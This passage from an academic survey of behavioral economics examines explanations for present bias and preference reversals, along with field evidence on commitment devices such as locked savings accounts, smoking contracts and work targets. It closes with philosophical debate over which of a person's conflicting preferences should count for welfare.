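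Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, argue that Sozou's model predicts the opposite of the reversals economists want to explain. Their example is someone who plans in February to do her taxes on April 1 instead of putting them off. If April 1 comes and Congress hasn't repealed the tax laws, she has less hope of escaping the chore and so less reason to delay it. Strictly, if one event would cancel the chore on both April 1 and the later date, a person who reasoned correctly in February has already allowed for this, so her ranking shouldn't change at all and she still wouldn't start to procrastinate.

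Dasgupta and Maskin's own explanation relies on uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. To illustrate, suppose a bird can watch either raspberries worth 10, which will be ripe by day 2, or blackberries worth 12.5, which will be ripe by day 4. Each kind has a 20 percent chance of ripening on each earlier day, and each day there is a 20 percent chance that crows take everything.

| | Raspberries | Blackberries |
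|---|---|---|
| Expected value at the start | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| Expected value after a day when nothing ripened and no crows came | 8.0 | 7.7 |

The bird first chooses the blackberries, then switches to the raspberries. The blackberries appealed to it partly because they might ripen early, and this becomes less likely as the days pass. The raspberries also become less likely to ripen early, but this matters less because they are due sooner and are worth less. Switching is in the bird's interest, so its preferences are consistent.

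Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that natural selection gave animals and people urges suited to such situations. In an experiment with fixed payment dates, the urge to switch would be a mistake, and a person who gave in to it would have a real self-control problem. Their theory is therefore more an explanation of where present bias might come from than an alternative to it. The theory also requires the larger reward to have a reasonable chance of arriving early.

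### The pull of certainty

Experimenters usually pay what they promise, but people often treat even a very small risk as a large one, which psychologists call the certainty effect. Suppose that each week of delay adds a 1 percent risk of not being paid, and that a person treats a 99 percent chance like 90 percent, a 96 percent chance like 83 percent, and a 95 percent chance like 82 percent. She takes $100 today over $110 in a week, because the later payment is worth only 0.90 × $110 = $99 to her. If both payments are delayed by another four weeks, she prefers the $110, because it is now worth about $90 to her (0.82 × $110) and the $100 is worth $83 (0.83 × $100).

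In 1995 Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma found that people's preference for an immediate payment became much weaker when both payments were uncertain. Present bias doesn't predict this, since halving the chance of both payments should leave their ranking unchanged. But the preference should weaken if people favor immediate payments because they are certain, since making them uncertain removes that advantage. Halevy developed a theory based on this idea in 2008.

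The certainty effect explains reversals best when they involve an immediate payment. It explains less well why some of the people Ainslie and Haendel questioned switched between payments that were all months away.

### Misjudging time and comparing numbers

People may also perceive time inaccurately. Suppose a wait feels as long as the square root of its true length in months, so that four months feels only twice as long as one. A person who discounts by 10 percent for each unit of felt time gives a reward one month away a weight of 0.9. Her choice between two future rewards depends on which length of time she misjudges.

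| Weight of the later reward relative to the sooner one | Today or in 1 month | In 12 months or in 13 |
|---|---|---|
| She misjudges each date's distance from today | 0.90 | 0.985 |
| She misjudges the gap between the two dates | 0.90 | 0.90 |

In the first case she becomes less patient as both rewards approach, like a hyperbolic discounter. Ericson and Laibson compare this to an optical illusion. Someone who learns of it will try to correct her judgement, and has no obvious reason to restrict her choices.

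In the second case she never reverses a preference, but her discount rate still seems to fall as the interval gets longer. Four months count as two units of felt time, with a weight of 0.81. If an experimenter asks about the four months one at a time, the weights multiply to 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. People discount more over a period when it is divided into parts, which is called subadditivity. Daniel Read proposed it in 2001 as an explanation for apparently hyperbolic discounting, and Ericson and Laibson describe it as a robust finding.

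Subadditivity is a problem for any discount function. In the example, the person is indifferent between $100 now and about $111 in a month, and three more one-month steps at the same rate raise the equivalent amount to $152 in four months. But when asked directly, she needs only $123 in four months to give up $100 now. No set of fixed weights on dates can produce both amounts.

Subadditivity could explain the whole fall in the discount rates Thaler found, but not the reversals Kirby and Herrnstein found, since their participants switched their choices as both rewards drew nearer.

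Statistical comparisons between these theories should account for how flexible each formula is. *Theory as data compression* (2026) compares the hyperbola with a formula that Jane Ebert and Prelec based on insensitivity to time. The two have the same number of parameters, but Ebert and Prelec's can also describe people who become more impatient at longer delays. Because it can fit more patterns of answers, including ones that arise by chance, a closer fit is weaker evidence for it than for the hyperbola.

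Rubinstein thinks people may not be discounting at all. In his account, they look for a feature, such as the amount or the date, on which the two options are similar, ignore it, and decide on the other. Thirty days and 31 days look alike, so a person compares $100 with $110 and takes the larger sum. Today and tomorrow don't look alike, so the date matters. Rubinstein reported in 2003 that he could reject hyperbolic discounting with the same kind of evidence that others had used against exponential discounting, and that similarity explained his results better. But it is hard to predict what people will find similar. The rule also explains little about choices involving snacks or naps, where there are no numbers to compare.

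Botond Kőszegi and Adam Szeidl proposed a related theory in 2013, in which people give too much weight to whichever differences stand out. One trip to the gym takes obvious effort this evening, while its benefit is easy to overlook because it is spread thinly over later days. A year of regular exercise takes much more effort but also has a large benefit, so the same person may favour it. The theory would also help explain why people become more patient when they choose for a whole series at once, which Ainslie attributes to hyperbolic discounting.

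### A blurred view of the future

Xavier Gabaix and Laibson have proposed that people care about the future as much as the present but can't foresee it clearly. A person estimates how much she will enjoy something, and the further off it is, the less reliable her estimate. Since she knows this, she adjusts the estimate towards how enjoyable such things usually are.

The adjustment can produce Mazur's formula again. Measure pleasures as differences from the average, and let s² be their variance. If the error in her impression has a variance of n² for each day of delay, the best estimate she can make is her impression multiplied by

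s² / (s² + n²D) = 1/(1 + kD), where k = n²/s².

When a person's error in imagining future pleasures is as large as the natural variation in those pleasures, she counts only half of what she imagines. She will look impatient and may change her mind as the date approaches, but only because she can imagine the pleasure more accurately by then. Ericson and Laibson point out that she has no self-control problem, and so no wish to restrict her later choices.

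*Toward an Attentional Model of Time Discounting* (2025) derives a formula similar to Mazur's from limited attention. If the person starts out perfectly patient, the weight on a single reward at delay D is 1/(1 + De^(−v)), where v increases with the reward's value. The term e^(−v) replaces Mazur's k and is smaller for larger rewards, so larger rewards are discounted less steeply. Mazur's formula does not explain this pattern, known as the magnitude effect.

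### Hyperbolic answers without any delay

If people give hyperbolic answers because valuing delayed payments is difficult, they should do the same in equally difficult problems that involve no waiting. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, tested this with what they call atemporal mirrors. Instead of valuing $50 paid in 12 months, people valued an immediate payment of $50 shrunk 12 times, by 4 percent each time. The correct answer is 50 × 0.96¹², or about $30.60, whatever the person's time preferences.

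All 500 participants answered both kinds of question. In the mirrors, they valued payments too low after a few shrinkings and too high after many. Their implied yearly discount rate fell by 4.8 percentage points for every 12 further shrinkings, compared with 5.6 points for every further year of real delay. Enke and colleagues fitted the beta-delta model to the mirrors and got a β of 0.85, even though the mirrors involved no waiting. Answers to matching questions of the two kinds had a correlation of 0.34, which is high for this field.

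Two further experiments support the same conclusion. Enke and colleagues asked 645 people how certain they were of their answers about delayed payments, and repeated some questions to check for consistency. The discount rate declined only a tenth as strongly in answers that people were sure of and repeated as in the rest. In another experiment, they wrote the amounts or dates as arithmetic problems and set a time limit, and the answers became more hyperbolic.

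The mirrors are evidence against Gabaix and Laibson's version of the theory, in which the difficulty lies in looking into the future. They suggest that combining several numbers into one value is hard enough by itself. But the results may overstate how similar the two tasks are. The mirrors and the questions about delay both used lists of choices, so a habit such as switching near the middle of every list would produce similar errors in both. The questions about delay were also hypothetical, although Enke and colleagues found the same link with uncertainty when they paid people in restaurant vouchers. It is unclear how far the explanation applies to snacks, tedious work or Mazur's pigeons. In the version they published in 2025, Enke and colleagues limit their hypothesis to discount rates over money.

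One sign of present bias did not appear in the mirrors. When Enke and colleagues postponed both payments by the same few months, people's yearly discount rate fell by 4.2 points, whereas the corresponding change in the mirrors raised it by 3.8 points. Mistakes therefore don't explain why people are more patient when both payments are in the future, and may partly hide how much more patient they are. The 4.2-point fall was much smaller than the estimates of β from the full set of answers would suggest.

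### New circumstances and wrong forecasts

Reversals over time seem harder to explain in other ways. Read and van Leeuwen's participants shifted strongly towards unhealthy snacks when they chose again on the day they received them, whereas random changes in their circumstances would probably have cancelled out.

Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, show that this reasoning is mistaken. In their example, each person has a 20 percent chance of having eaten too much on the day. If she has, the healthy snack is better for her by 5 units, and if she hasn't, the unhealthy one is better by 1. Someone who doesn't know in advance whether she will have eaten too much should choose the healthy snack, because 0.2 × 5 is more than 0.8 × 1. Suppose that 38 percent of people don't know in advance and the rest do. Then 50 percent choose the healthy snack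 in advance and 20 percent choose it on the day, roughly as in Read and van Leeuwen's experiment. Nobody switches from the unhealthy snack to the healthy one, even though everyone's preferences are consistent.

The example works because choices show which option a person prefers but not by how much. If even one person in a hundred still wants the healthy snack on the day, she may want it so badly that choosing it in advance was the best decision for everyone. Strack and Taubinsky prove a general result for options that lie on a line, such as amounts of work, when people like an option less the further it is from their favourite. If an economist observes the complete advance ranking, the data rule out consistent preferences only if people rank some pair of options one way in advance and always the other way later. Strack and Taubinsky know of no experiment of this kind with such a result.

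The same problem affects estimates of β from choices about work. Strack and Taubinsky imagine people who plan to split a task evenly between two dates but, when the first date comes, choose to do an average of 45 percent of it that day. This roughly matches the experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger. The implied β depends on what people learned in the meantime and on how quickly effort becomes more unpleasant as they do more.

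| What people learn by the first date | β if the cost of effort grows with its square | β if it grows with its cube |
|---|---|---|
| How hard the work will be on both dates | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Only how hard it will be on the first date | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Only how hard it will be on the second date | 0.93 | 1.11 |

The first row corresponds to the usual method of estimation. Strack and Taubinsky calculate that any β between 0.66 and 1.12 could fit the actual experiment, even after they discard the most extreme fifth of the individual estimates.

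This matters because people's circumstances seem to change a good deal. In the grocery experiment by Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger, the correlation between how far a person switched towards unhealthy food on one occasion and on another was only 0.2 to 0.33. Lasting differences between people therefore explain at most 11 percent of the variation.

Strack and Taubinsky also describe a test that can detect inconsistency. The experimenter asks people, in advance and again on the day, how much they would pay, at a much later date, to get the snack they prefer. Suppose that, when asked in advance, someone would pay $1 to get the healthy snack instead of the unhealthy one. On the day, she would pay $5 for the healthy snack 20 percent of the time and $1 for the unhealthy one otherwise, so the healthy snack is worth 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = $0.20 more to her on average. If her preferences were consistent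 and her expectations correct, the two figures would be equal. The test assumes that her appetite doesn't affect how much she values the later money. Augenblick and Rabin's experiment on work and wages comes close to this design, so their β of 0.83 is better evidence of inconsistency than most.

Even this test doesn't separate present bias from a wrong forecast. In 2003 Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin named people's tendency to expect their future tastes to resemble their present ones "projection bias". In their model, a person's prediction lies between how she will actually feel and how she feels now. Suppose the office worker doesn't discount the future at all, and going to the gym has a benefit of 8 units. On Monday morning, when she is rested, going seems to take 4 units of effort, but on Tuesday evening it will take 9. If she predicts the midpoint, 6.5, she plans on Monday to go the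 next evening, but on Tuesday she finds that it isn't worth the effort.

Read and van Leeuwen found some evidence for projection bias. People who were hungry when they chose a snack for the following week were more likely to choose an unhealthy one, even if they would eat it at a time when they were unlikely to be hungry. But projection bias can push a plan in either direction, depending on how the person feels when she makes it, so it doesn't easily explain why people shifted towards unhealthy snacks on average across all the conditions.

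### Telling the explanations apart

Ericson and Laibson sort the theories by whether a person's preferences are consistent and whether she would want to restrict her own later choices.

| | Consistent preferences | Inconsistent preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Wants commitment | Gul and Pesendorfer's temptation; the long-run self in two-self models | Present bias, if she is at least partly aware of it; other hyperbolic discounting |
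| Doesn't want commitment | Exponential discounting; real risk; a blurred view of the future | Present bias, if she is fully naive; misperceived time or risk; some other kinds of short-sightedness |

An economist can tell the rows apart by offering people a restriction whose only benefit is that it limits their later choices. This test is imperfect, because someone who is fully aware of her present bias may refuse the restriction if she can't foresee what she will need. The columns are harder to tell apart, because an economist can't determine from choices alone whether preferences are consistent.

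Other observations separate present bias from particular rivals.

| Observation | With present bias | With the rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Offer the choice again when the sooner payment is due | She may switch to it | Unknown hazard: she keeps waiting |
| Make both payments equally uncertain | Her ranking stays the same | Certainty effect: the sooner payment loses its special appeal |
| Delay both payments equally | She becomes more patient | Misjudged gaps: nothing changes |
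| Have her plan while as tired as she will be on the day | She still plans to exercise and then doesn't | Projection bias: she plans what she will do |
| Describe the later reward more clearly | She is still biased towards the present | Blurred view: she becomes more patient |
| Offer to remove an option she is sure to resist | She won't pay | Temptation: she pays |

How people respond to advice may also help show whether they are present-biased or find the problem difficult. Enke and Graeber found that people who were unsure of their answers about delayed payments were much more likely to follow an expert's recommendation, as one would expect if they found the problem difficult. A present-biased person who knows she will want to nap on Tuesday instead of exercising has little use for an expert's opinion on whether to exercise.

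## Commitment: paying to restrict one's own choices

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders not to release him however much he begs. Economists call such an arrangement a commitment device, because he uses it to restrict his own later choices. Other devices penalise a choice instead of preventing it. Schelling described drug addicts who write a confession to the person they most fear will find out, and leave it with someone who will post it if they relapse.

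Commitment devices differ in how firmly they bind. A hard commitment, such as a savings account locked until Christmas, removes an option or attaches a real penalty to it. A soft commitment relies on psychological pressure or slight inconvenience, as when someone keeps money for school fees in a box that she could easily break open. Under a deferred default, a person agrees now to a change that will happen later unless she acts to cancel it.

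### What wanting commitment can reveal

People who expect temptation or foresee their own present bias have a reason to restrict their later choices, which exponential discounters lack. Economists therefore treat demand for a restriction with no other benefit as the clearest sign that a person expects a self-control problem.

Restrictions can have benefits other than self-control, and these are hard to rule out. Ericson and Laibson exclude commitments aimed at other people, such as when a general burns the bridge behind her to show the enemy that her army won't retreat. O'Donoghue and Rabin warn that people also commit themselves so they can enjoy looking forward to something. Houses and pensions tie up money, but they tend to earn more than accessible savings, so even a naive person has reason to buy them.

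Some apparent commitments may just result from poor forecasts. Someone who keeps buying crisps in small packets, although large ones are better value, may be rationing herself. But O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that she may instead believe, every time, that she won't want many.

### Setting one's own deadlines

In *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance*, Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002) let 51 professionals on a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology set their own deadlines for three short papers. The students had to announce the dates before the second lecture, and would lose 1 percent of a paper's grade for each day it was late. Early submission had no advantage, because the instructor gave no grades or comments until the end of the course. The safest choice was the last day for all three papers, since anyone could still finish sooner. Only 27 percent of the students chose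 it. On average, they set their deadlines 42, 26 and 10 days before the end of the course.

Another 48 students, in a separate section, had fixed deadlines at the end of each third of the course. Their papers averaged a grade of 88.8, compared with 85.7 for the students who chose their own deadlines. Ariely and Wertenbroch concluded that people know they procrastinate but don't set the best deadlines to prevent it. However, they assigned whole sections, rather than individual students, to the two arrangements, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

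They then ran a randomised experiment in which 60 people proofread three texts over three weeks. Each text was computer-generated nonsense with 100 errors inserted. The proofreaders earned 10 cents per error found and lost $1 per day of delay. Those with weekly deadlines found the most errors and earned the most. Those who set their own deadlines came second, and those with a single deadline at the end came last.

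Another team repeated the proofreading experiment with 120 people and twice the pay, but did not get the same result. *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”* (2024; published in *Psychological Science* in 2026) reports that 37 of the 40 people who could set their own deadlines did so for the first two texts. But deadlines made no significant difference to how many errors people found, how late they were or how much they earned. Everyone in the original experiment submitted all three texts, whereas 51 of the 120 people in the new one never submitted the first.

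The 2024 manuscript also reports oddities in the original data. People who find many errors in one text should tend to find many in the next, and in the new experiment the correlations between texts were all above 0.8. In the original data they ranged from −0.21 to 0.48, and only one was statistically significant. The new experiment took place on computers more than 20 years later, which could explain some of the differences. But Nicholas Burger, Gary Charness and John Lynham also found in 2011 that people did worse when they had to meet intermediate targets. It is therefore doubtful that deadlines improve performance, although people in both proofreading experiments were willing to set them.

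### Locked accounts and automatic increases

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested a locked savings account with a small rural bank in the Philippines. Clients chose a target date or amount and could not withdraw their money until they reached it, except in emergencies such as illness. The account paid the same 4 percent interest as an ordinary one. The bank offered the locked account to 710 clients, and 202 (28 percent) opened one. Most of these also paid a small fee for a locked money box for which only the bank had the key.

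The bank chose clients at random to get the offer. A year later, those chosen had increased their savings by an average of 411 pesos more than the control group. The difference was only about $8, but it equaled 82 percent of their initial savings.

The average increase is weak evidence, however. It was significant only at the 10 percent level, and half the locked accounts received no deposit after the opening one. Bank staff also visited a third group only to encourage saving, and the average increase in that group was not significantly smaller.

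Because a few large deposits can distort an average, Ashraf and colleagues also measured the share of clients who had increased their savings at all. This share was 10 percentage points higher in the group chosen for the offer than in the control group, and 6 points higher than in the group that received only encouragement. Both differences were statistically significant, which makes it more likely that the lock itself helped.

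Some clients may have wanted to protect their savings from their families rather than from themselves. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines* reports that married women with little bargaining power spent more on goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances when offered the account. However, Ashraf and colleagues found that married women were no more likely than single women to open one. Women who reversed their preferences in survey questions about money were 16 percentage points more likely than other women to open an account, as one would expect if they foresaw a self-control problem. Among men, the difference was small and not statistically significant.

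Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi's Save More Tomorrow plan, described in 2004, uses a deferred default instead of locking savings away. American employees agree in advance to put part of their future pay rises into a retirement account. According to Ashraf and colleagues, people who joined increased their saving from 3.5 to 13.6 percent of income over 40 months, and typically stayed in the plan when the rises came. Employees chose whether to join, so those who did may have been more inclined to save anyway.

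Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) point out that employees can leave the plan by filling in a single form, so joining it does not show that they want to bind themselves. The plan would also suit people who dislike seeing their pay fall, since the extra saving comes out of a rise. Even a naive person with present bias may join, because the sacrifice comes later. Once enrolled, she may keep putting off the form she needs to leave.

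### Penalties for smoking and slow work

Giné and colleagues worked with the same Philippine bank to offer smokers a contract that penalized them for failing to quit. A smoker who signed deposited at least 50 pesos, about $1, and could add more during the next six months. He was then supposed to take a urine test for nicotine. If he passed, he got his money back without interest. If he failed or didn't take the test, the bank gave the money to charity.

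Of the 781 smokers who received the offer, 83 (11 percent) signed. The average signer put about 550 pesos at risk, roughly what he would have spent on cigarettes in those six months. When the bank offered to collect the deposits every week, 12 percent of smokers signed, compared with only 4 percent when they had to go to a branch. The convenience of the weekly visits, or the pressure they created, may have been part of the appeal.

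A year after making the offer, the bank gave a surprise test to everyone it could find, with no deposits at stake. Smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, depending on how one counts people who weren't tested. Giné and colleagues infer that the contract helped people quit for good.

The signers cannot account for the whole effect, though. In the study's largest wave, 24 percent of the signers who took the surprise test passed it, compared with 18 percent of the smokers who refused the contract and 14 percent of the control group. Signers made up only about an eighth of the tested smokers who had received the offer. Even if none of them would have quit without the contract, they could explain at most 3 points of the 5-point difference between all tested smokers who received the offer and the control group. Giné and colleagues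 suggest that the offer itself may have encouraged some people to quit, but chance may also have exaggerated the difference.

In *Self-Control at Work* (2015), Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan studied full-time workers at an Indian data-entry firm for 13 months. The workers earned a fixed rate for each field they entered accurately. On some days, they could also set themselves a target. They received the usual rate if they met it and half that rate if they missed it. A target could therefore reduce a worker's pay but never increase it.

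A worker who foresees her present bias may want a target anyway. In the example below, she is paid at the end of the week, her β is 0.7, and her target requires more effort.

| | Less effort | More effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, and cost of the effort | 60 and 20 | 100 and 50 |
| Value before work starts | 0.7 × (60 − 20) = 28 | 0.7 × (100 − 50) = 35 |
| Value while working, without a target | 0.7 × 60 − 20 = 22 | 0.7 × 100 − 50 = 20 |
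| Value while working, with a target | 0.7 × 30 − 20 = 1 | 0.7 × 100 − 50 = 20 |

A worker with present bias plans to work hard, but changes her mind once the effort is immediate. If she has a target and would lose half her pay by missing it, she works as hard as she planned. Someone with no present bias would do so without a target.

Workers who could set targets did so 36 percent of the time. Kaur and colleagues estimate that targets raised output by 6 percent among the workers who set them, about as much as an 18 percent increase in the rate of pay would have. Workers also produced 8 percent more on payday than at the start of the weekly pay cycle. Exponential discounting could explain this increase only if workers discounted the future by about 4 percent a day. Workers whose output rose more than average as payday approached were 49 percent more likely to set targets.

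### Commitments that fail

Two-thirds of the smokers who signed the contract failed to quit and lost their deposits, but signing could still have been sensible. Suppose quitting is worth 50 units to a smoker, his deposit is worth 10, and the contract raises his chance of quitting from 15 to 35 percent. On average, he gains 0.2 × 50 = 10 units from the higher chance of quitting and loses 0.65 × 10 = 6.5 units of his deposit, so he should sign even though he will probably fail.

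But many signers seem to have been too optimistic. Before they heard about the contract, 74 percent of them had said they would quit within six months, compared with 48 percent of the smokers who refused it. The signers who failed had an average of 277 pesos at risk in their accounts, compared with 1,080 pesos for those who passed. Those who failed may have deposited too little to deter themselves from smoking, or stopped making deposits once they realised they would fail.

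In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2020) studied another Philippine savings account, in which clients agreed to make regular deposits and chose their own penalty for missing them. Offering the account greatly increased average savings at the bank, but many clients defaulted on their contracts.

Partial naivety can explain why people choose penalties that are too small. Suppose making a deposit lowers a client's satisfaction by 10 units now and raises it by 12 later, and she would feel any penalty immediately. If her β is 0.7, the later benefit counts for only 8.4 when the deposit is due, so only a penalty of more than 1.6 will get her to make it. If she expects her β to be 0.8, she thinks the benefit will count for 9.6 and that a penalty of 0.5 will be enough. She signs, misses the deposit and pays the penalty. She would have been better off without the contract, whereas a fully naive person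 would have seen no reason to sign it.

A person may default on a commitment contract because she lost her job or fell ill, not because she misjudged her self-control. But when many people break contracts they chose, it is more likely that they expected to behave better than they did. Signing shows that a person expects some difficulty with self-control, but she can still underestimate it.

### Why most people refuse

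Most people turned down the locked account and the smoking contract. Ericson and Laibson list two open questions: why businesses rarely sell pure commitment, and why people will usually pay little for it, even in experiments designed to measure their demand. Naivety is one possible answer, and it fits Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger's grocery experiment, in which the customers who refused to commit had been more inconsistent than those who accepted.

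Laibson showed in 2015 that modest uncertainty and a modest cost of commitment can remove the demand for it, even among people fully aware of their present bias. The data-entry example helps to show why. Before work starts, β cancels and can be left out. More effort is then worth 100 − 50 = 50 to the worker and less effort is worth 60 − 20 = 40, so a target that makes her work harder gains her 10 units on a normal day.

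Suppose the computer network is sometimes so slow that she can't reach the target however hard she tries. On such a day she still produces what she would have produced with less effort, but missing the target halves her pay from 60 to 30.

| Chance of a slow network | Average gain from setting the target |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 10 percent | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6 |
| 20 percent | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 |
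| 30 percent | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2 |

If the network is slow one day in five, a worker who is fully aware of her present bias will refuse a target that costs her more than 2 units to arrange. If it is slow three days in ten, she will refuse the target even when it costs nothing. Her present bias is equally strong in both cases, so her refusal doesn't show that she lacks a self-control problem or is unaware of one.

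Uncertainty may also explain an unexpected result in the data-entry experiment. Hyperbolic discounting predicts that people will want stricter targets when they choose further in advance, but Kaur and colleagues found that workers were about as likely to set a target in the morning as on the evening before. By the morning, workers knew more about how the day would go, partly because they had finished their commute, which could take up to two hours. On days with little of this uncertainty, workers did set targets more often when they chose the evening before. Kaur and colleagues proposed this explanation only after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test.

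Some people may also refuse a new commitment because they already have others. Jobs often come with fixed hours, a minimum output and supervision, which make it harder to slack off. Kaur and colleagues suggest that employers provide these partly because self-control problems reduce profits as well as wages. Some of the data-entry workers also saved for large purchases by asking managers to hold back their earnings for weeks at a time.

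### Accepting commitment by mistake

People may also accept a commitment they don't want. In a study of gym attendance published in 2022, Mariana Carrera and her colleagues found that gym-goers chose both contracts to go more often and contracts to go less often. Someone afraid of skipping workouts has a reason to choose the first kind but not the second. Accepting both suggests that people misunderstood the offers, judged their value carelessly or tended to say yes.

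Researchers can use the opposite contract to estimate roughly how common such mistakes are. Suppose 50% of a gym's members accept a contract to go more often and 30% accept one to go less often. If everyone in the second group is making a mistake, and mistakes are equally common with both contracts, only about 20% of members accept the first contract because they want it. The Philippine experiments offered no opposite contract, so some people who opened a locked account or signed the smoking contract may have done so by mistake.

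Mistakes are especially likely when accepting a commitment costs nothing and people choose only once, as in the Berkeley experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger. The data-entry workers, by contrast, chose repeatedly and lost pay when they missed a target.

At first, many workers tried out targets whether or not their output rose towards payday. With experience, those whose output rose more became more likely than the others to set targets, and after two months the difference was 20 percentage points. Confusion should have faded with practice, and it would not explain why these workers in particular kept choosing a contract that could only reduce their pay.

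## Which preference is the person's own?

A locked savings account protects the client who opens it from her own later wish to spend. Whether it makes her better off depends on which of her wishes should count. Economists usually treat people's choices as evidence of what is good for them, but her choices conflict. So do the wishes of these three people:

- A smoker wants to quit except when he craves a cigarette, and then he smokes.
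- A pregnant woman asks her obstetrician to withhold anaesthesia during the birth, even if she begs for it. In labour, she begs for it. Schelling, who described such requests in 1984, added that some women did not even want a mask of nitrous oxide within reach, because they knew they would use it.
- A man saves all his life, passing up holidays and dinners with friends. At 65 he has plenty of money and regrets the pleasures he missed.

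In 2006, Ran Kivetz and Anat Keinan studied regrets like the saver's and found that people's guilt about indulging themselves fades with time, while their regret about having chosen work over pleasure grows.

### The long-run criterion

Ericson and Laibson write that economists often use the long-run criterion to judge welfare when preferences conflict. This means judging a person's welfare by the preferences she would have without present bias, with β set to 1. At β = 1 instead of 0.7, exercise is worth 8 − 6 = 2 units more to the office worker than her nap, so by this criterion the nap makes her worse off.

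The argument for the criterion has four steps:

1. The person ranks the options one way at every date except the moment of choice.
2. Only the nearness of one option explains the exception.
3. Nearness alone is no reason to prefer something.
4. So the ranking she holds at the other dates states what she wants.

O'Donoghue and Rabin expect economists to come to regard this as the best single criterion. They accept that nobody has settled the matter and advise economists to check whether their conclusions hold under other criteria.

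The criterion does not always favour the earlier plan. Suppose the pregnant woman expects giving birth without anaesthesia to bring 12 units of later satisfaction and 10 units of pain. In labour, with a β of 0.7, she counts the 12 as 8.4 and begs for relief. She is better off without anaesthesia if the pain is in fact 10 units, because 12 is more than 10, but better off with it if the pain is 15, whatever she said beforehand. To apply the criterion, the obstetrician would have to know how bad the pain is, and the woman in labour knows that best.

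### How many dates agree

In the beta-delta model, a person ranks a sooner and a later reward the same way at every date except the moment of choice. Under Mazur's formula, the ranking can reverse days before the sooner reward is due.

Counting dates is a weak argument, even if a person's preference differs on only one of them. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, point out that one could instead count how often a person meets each kind of decision. The office worker usually decides about the gym in the evening, when she is about to go, and hardly ever a week ahead, so this count would favour the nap. Bernheim and Rangel add that a person may judge best on a rare occasion. The number of dates therefore matters little unless her judgement is faulty at the moment of choice.

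### What else changes as the moment approaches

The delay may not be the only thing that changes between the plan and the choice. The pregnant woman was guessing what labour would feel like when she made her plan, and during labour she knows. Bernheim and Rangel describe two opposite views of such cases. Some people trust the choice made in advance, because the person is then removed from whatever causes lapses of self-control. Others trust the choice made in the moment, because they think the person can properly appreciate what is at stake only then.

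The person herself can't settle the question by choosing which of her choices should count, because she would have to choose in advance, and a decision made in advance can't show that decisions made in advance are better. Ericson and Laibson suggest that compulsory pension laws may be evidence about the right welfare criterion, but support for these laws has the same weakness, since people mostly vote on pensions long before they could spend the money. People also foresee other people's focus on the present better than their own, so they may support these laws to restrain others.

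The claim that only nearness has changed is more plausible for familiar choices. A man who has smoked for twenty years knows what a craving is like, and a woman giving birth for the third time knows what labour is like. For less familiar choices, the change of mind may reflect new information or an earlier mistake. If Gul and Pesendorfer's theory of temptation is right, the person has only one set of preferences, so nobody needs to choose between two.

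### Whether nearness is a reason

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued in the nineteenth century that a difference in time alone gives a person no reason to care more about one moment of her life than another. Many people find this obvious, since a toothache next month will hurt as much as one today.

An example in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) makes it less obvious that timing is never a reason to prefer one outcome to another. A patient wakes up in hospital and can't remember whether he had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or will have one hour of it later today. Most people in his position would hope that they had already had the ten hours, although that means more pain in total. They care about when the pain occurs, even though they can do nothing about it. Someone who thinks that timing is never a reason has to either call this hope a mistake or explain why it matters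 whether pain is past or future but not whether it is near or far.

The long-run criterion also removes only part of the preference for what is near, because it sets β to 1 but leaves δ unchanged. If nearness is no reason to prefer something, it is also a mistake for a person to discount each further year by 4 percent, and δ should be 1 too. But she discounts by 4 percent a year at every date, so a criterion that ignored this would no longer be based on her own preferences.

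Defenders of the criterion can reply that δ never makes the office worker disagree with herself. The argument then depends on consistency, but there is more than one way to be consistent. Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, in *Escaping Paternalism* (2020), deny that inconsistency shows which of a person's discount rates is the right one. The office worker would also be consistent if she always discounted by 30 percent a day, as she does between today and tomorrow, because she would plan to nap and then do so.

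Whitman argued in 2006 that a conflict between selves resembles a dispute between neighbours. Following the economist Ronald Coase, he pointed out that the harm in such disputes runs both ways. A noisy factory harms the people next door, but making it keep quiet harms its owner. If one self wants to exercise and another wants to nap, napping harms the first and preventing the nap harms the second. On this view, patience alone gives the patient self no special authority.

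A partial answer is that the long-run criterion uses preferences the office worker already has, while the alternative consistent rate would give her new ones. If she discounted by 30 percent every day, she would give a day one week away a weight of only 0.7⁷, or about 0.08. She never ranks future days that way, but she does use the long-run ranking whenever she compares two of them. However, the extra weight she puts on today is also hers, so this answer does not show that she would be right to ignore it.

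### Counting every self

Some economists avoid choosing between selves by treating the person at each date as a separate individual. They then apply the Pareto criterion, under which one plan is better than another if it is better for at least one self and worse for none.

Suppose a cigarette gives the smoker 6 units of pleasure at once and takes away 8 units of health the next day. He has β = 0.7 and δ = 1, and the plans cover two days on which he could smoke. Each self in the table cares only about the present and the future.

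| | Never smokes | Smokes today only | Smokes on both days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's self | 0 | 6 − 0.7 × 8 = 0.4 | 6 + 0.7 × (6 − 8 − 8) = −1 |
| Tomorrow's self | 0 | −8 | 6 − 8 − 0.7 × 8 = −7.6 |
| The next day's self | 0 | 0 | −8 |
| Long-run criterion | 0 | −2 | −4 |

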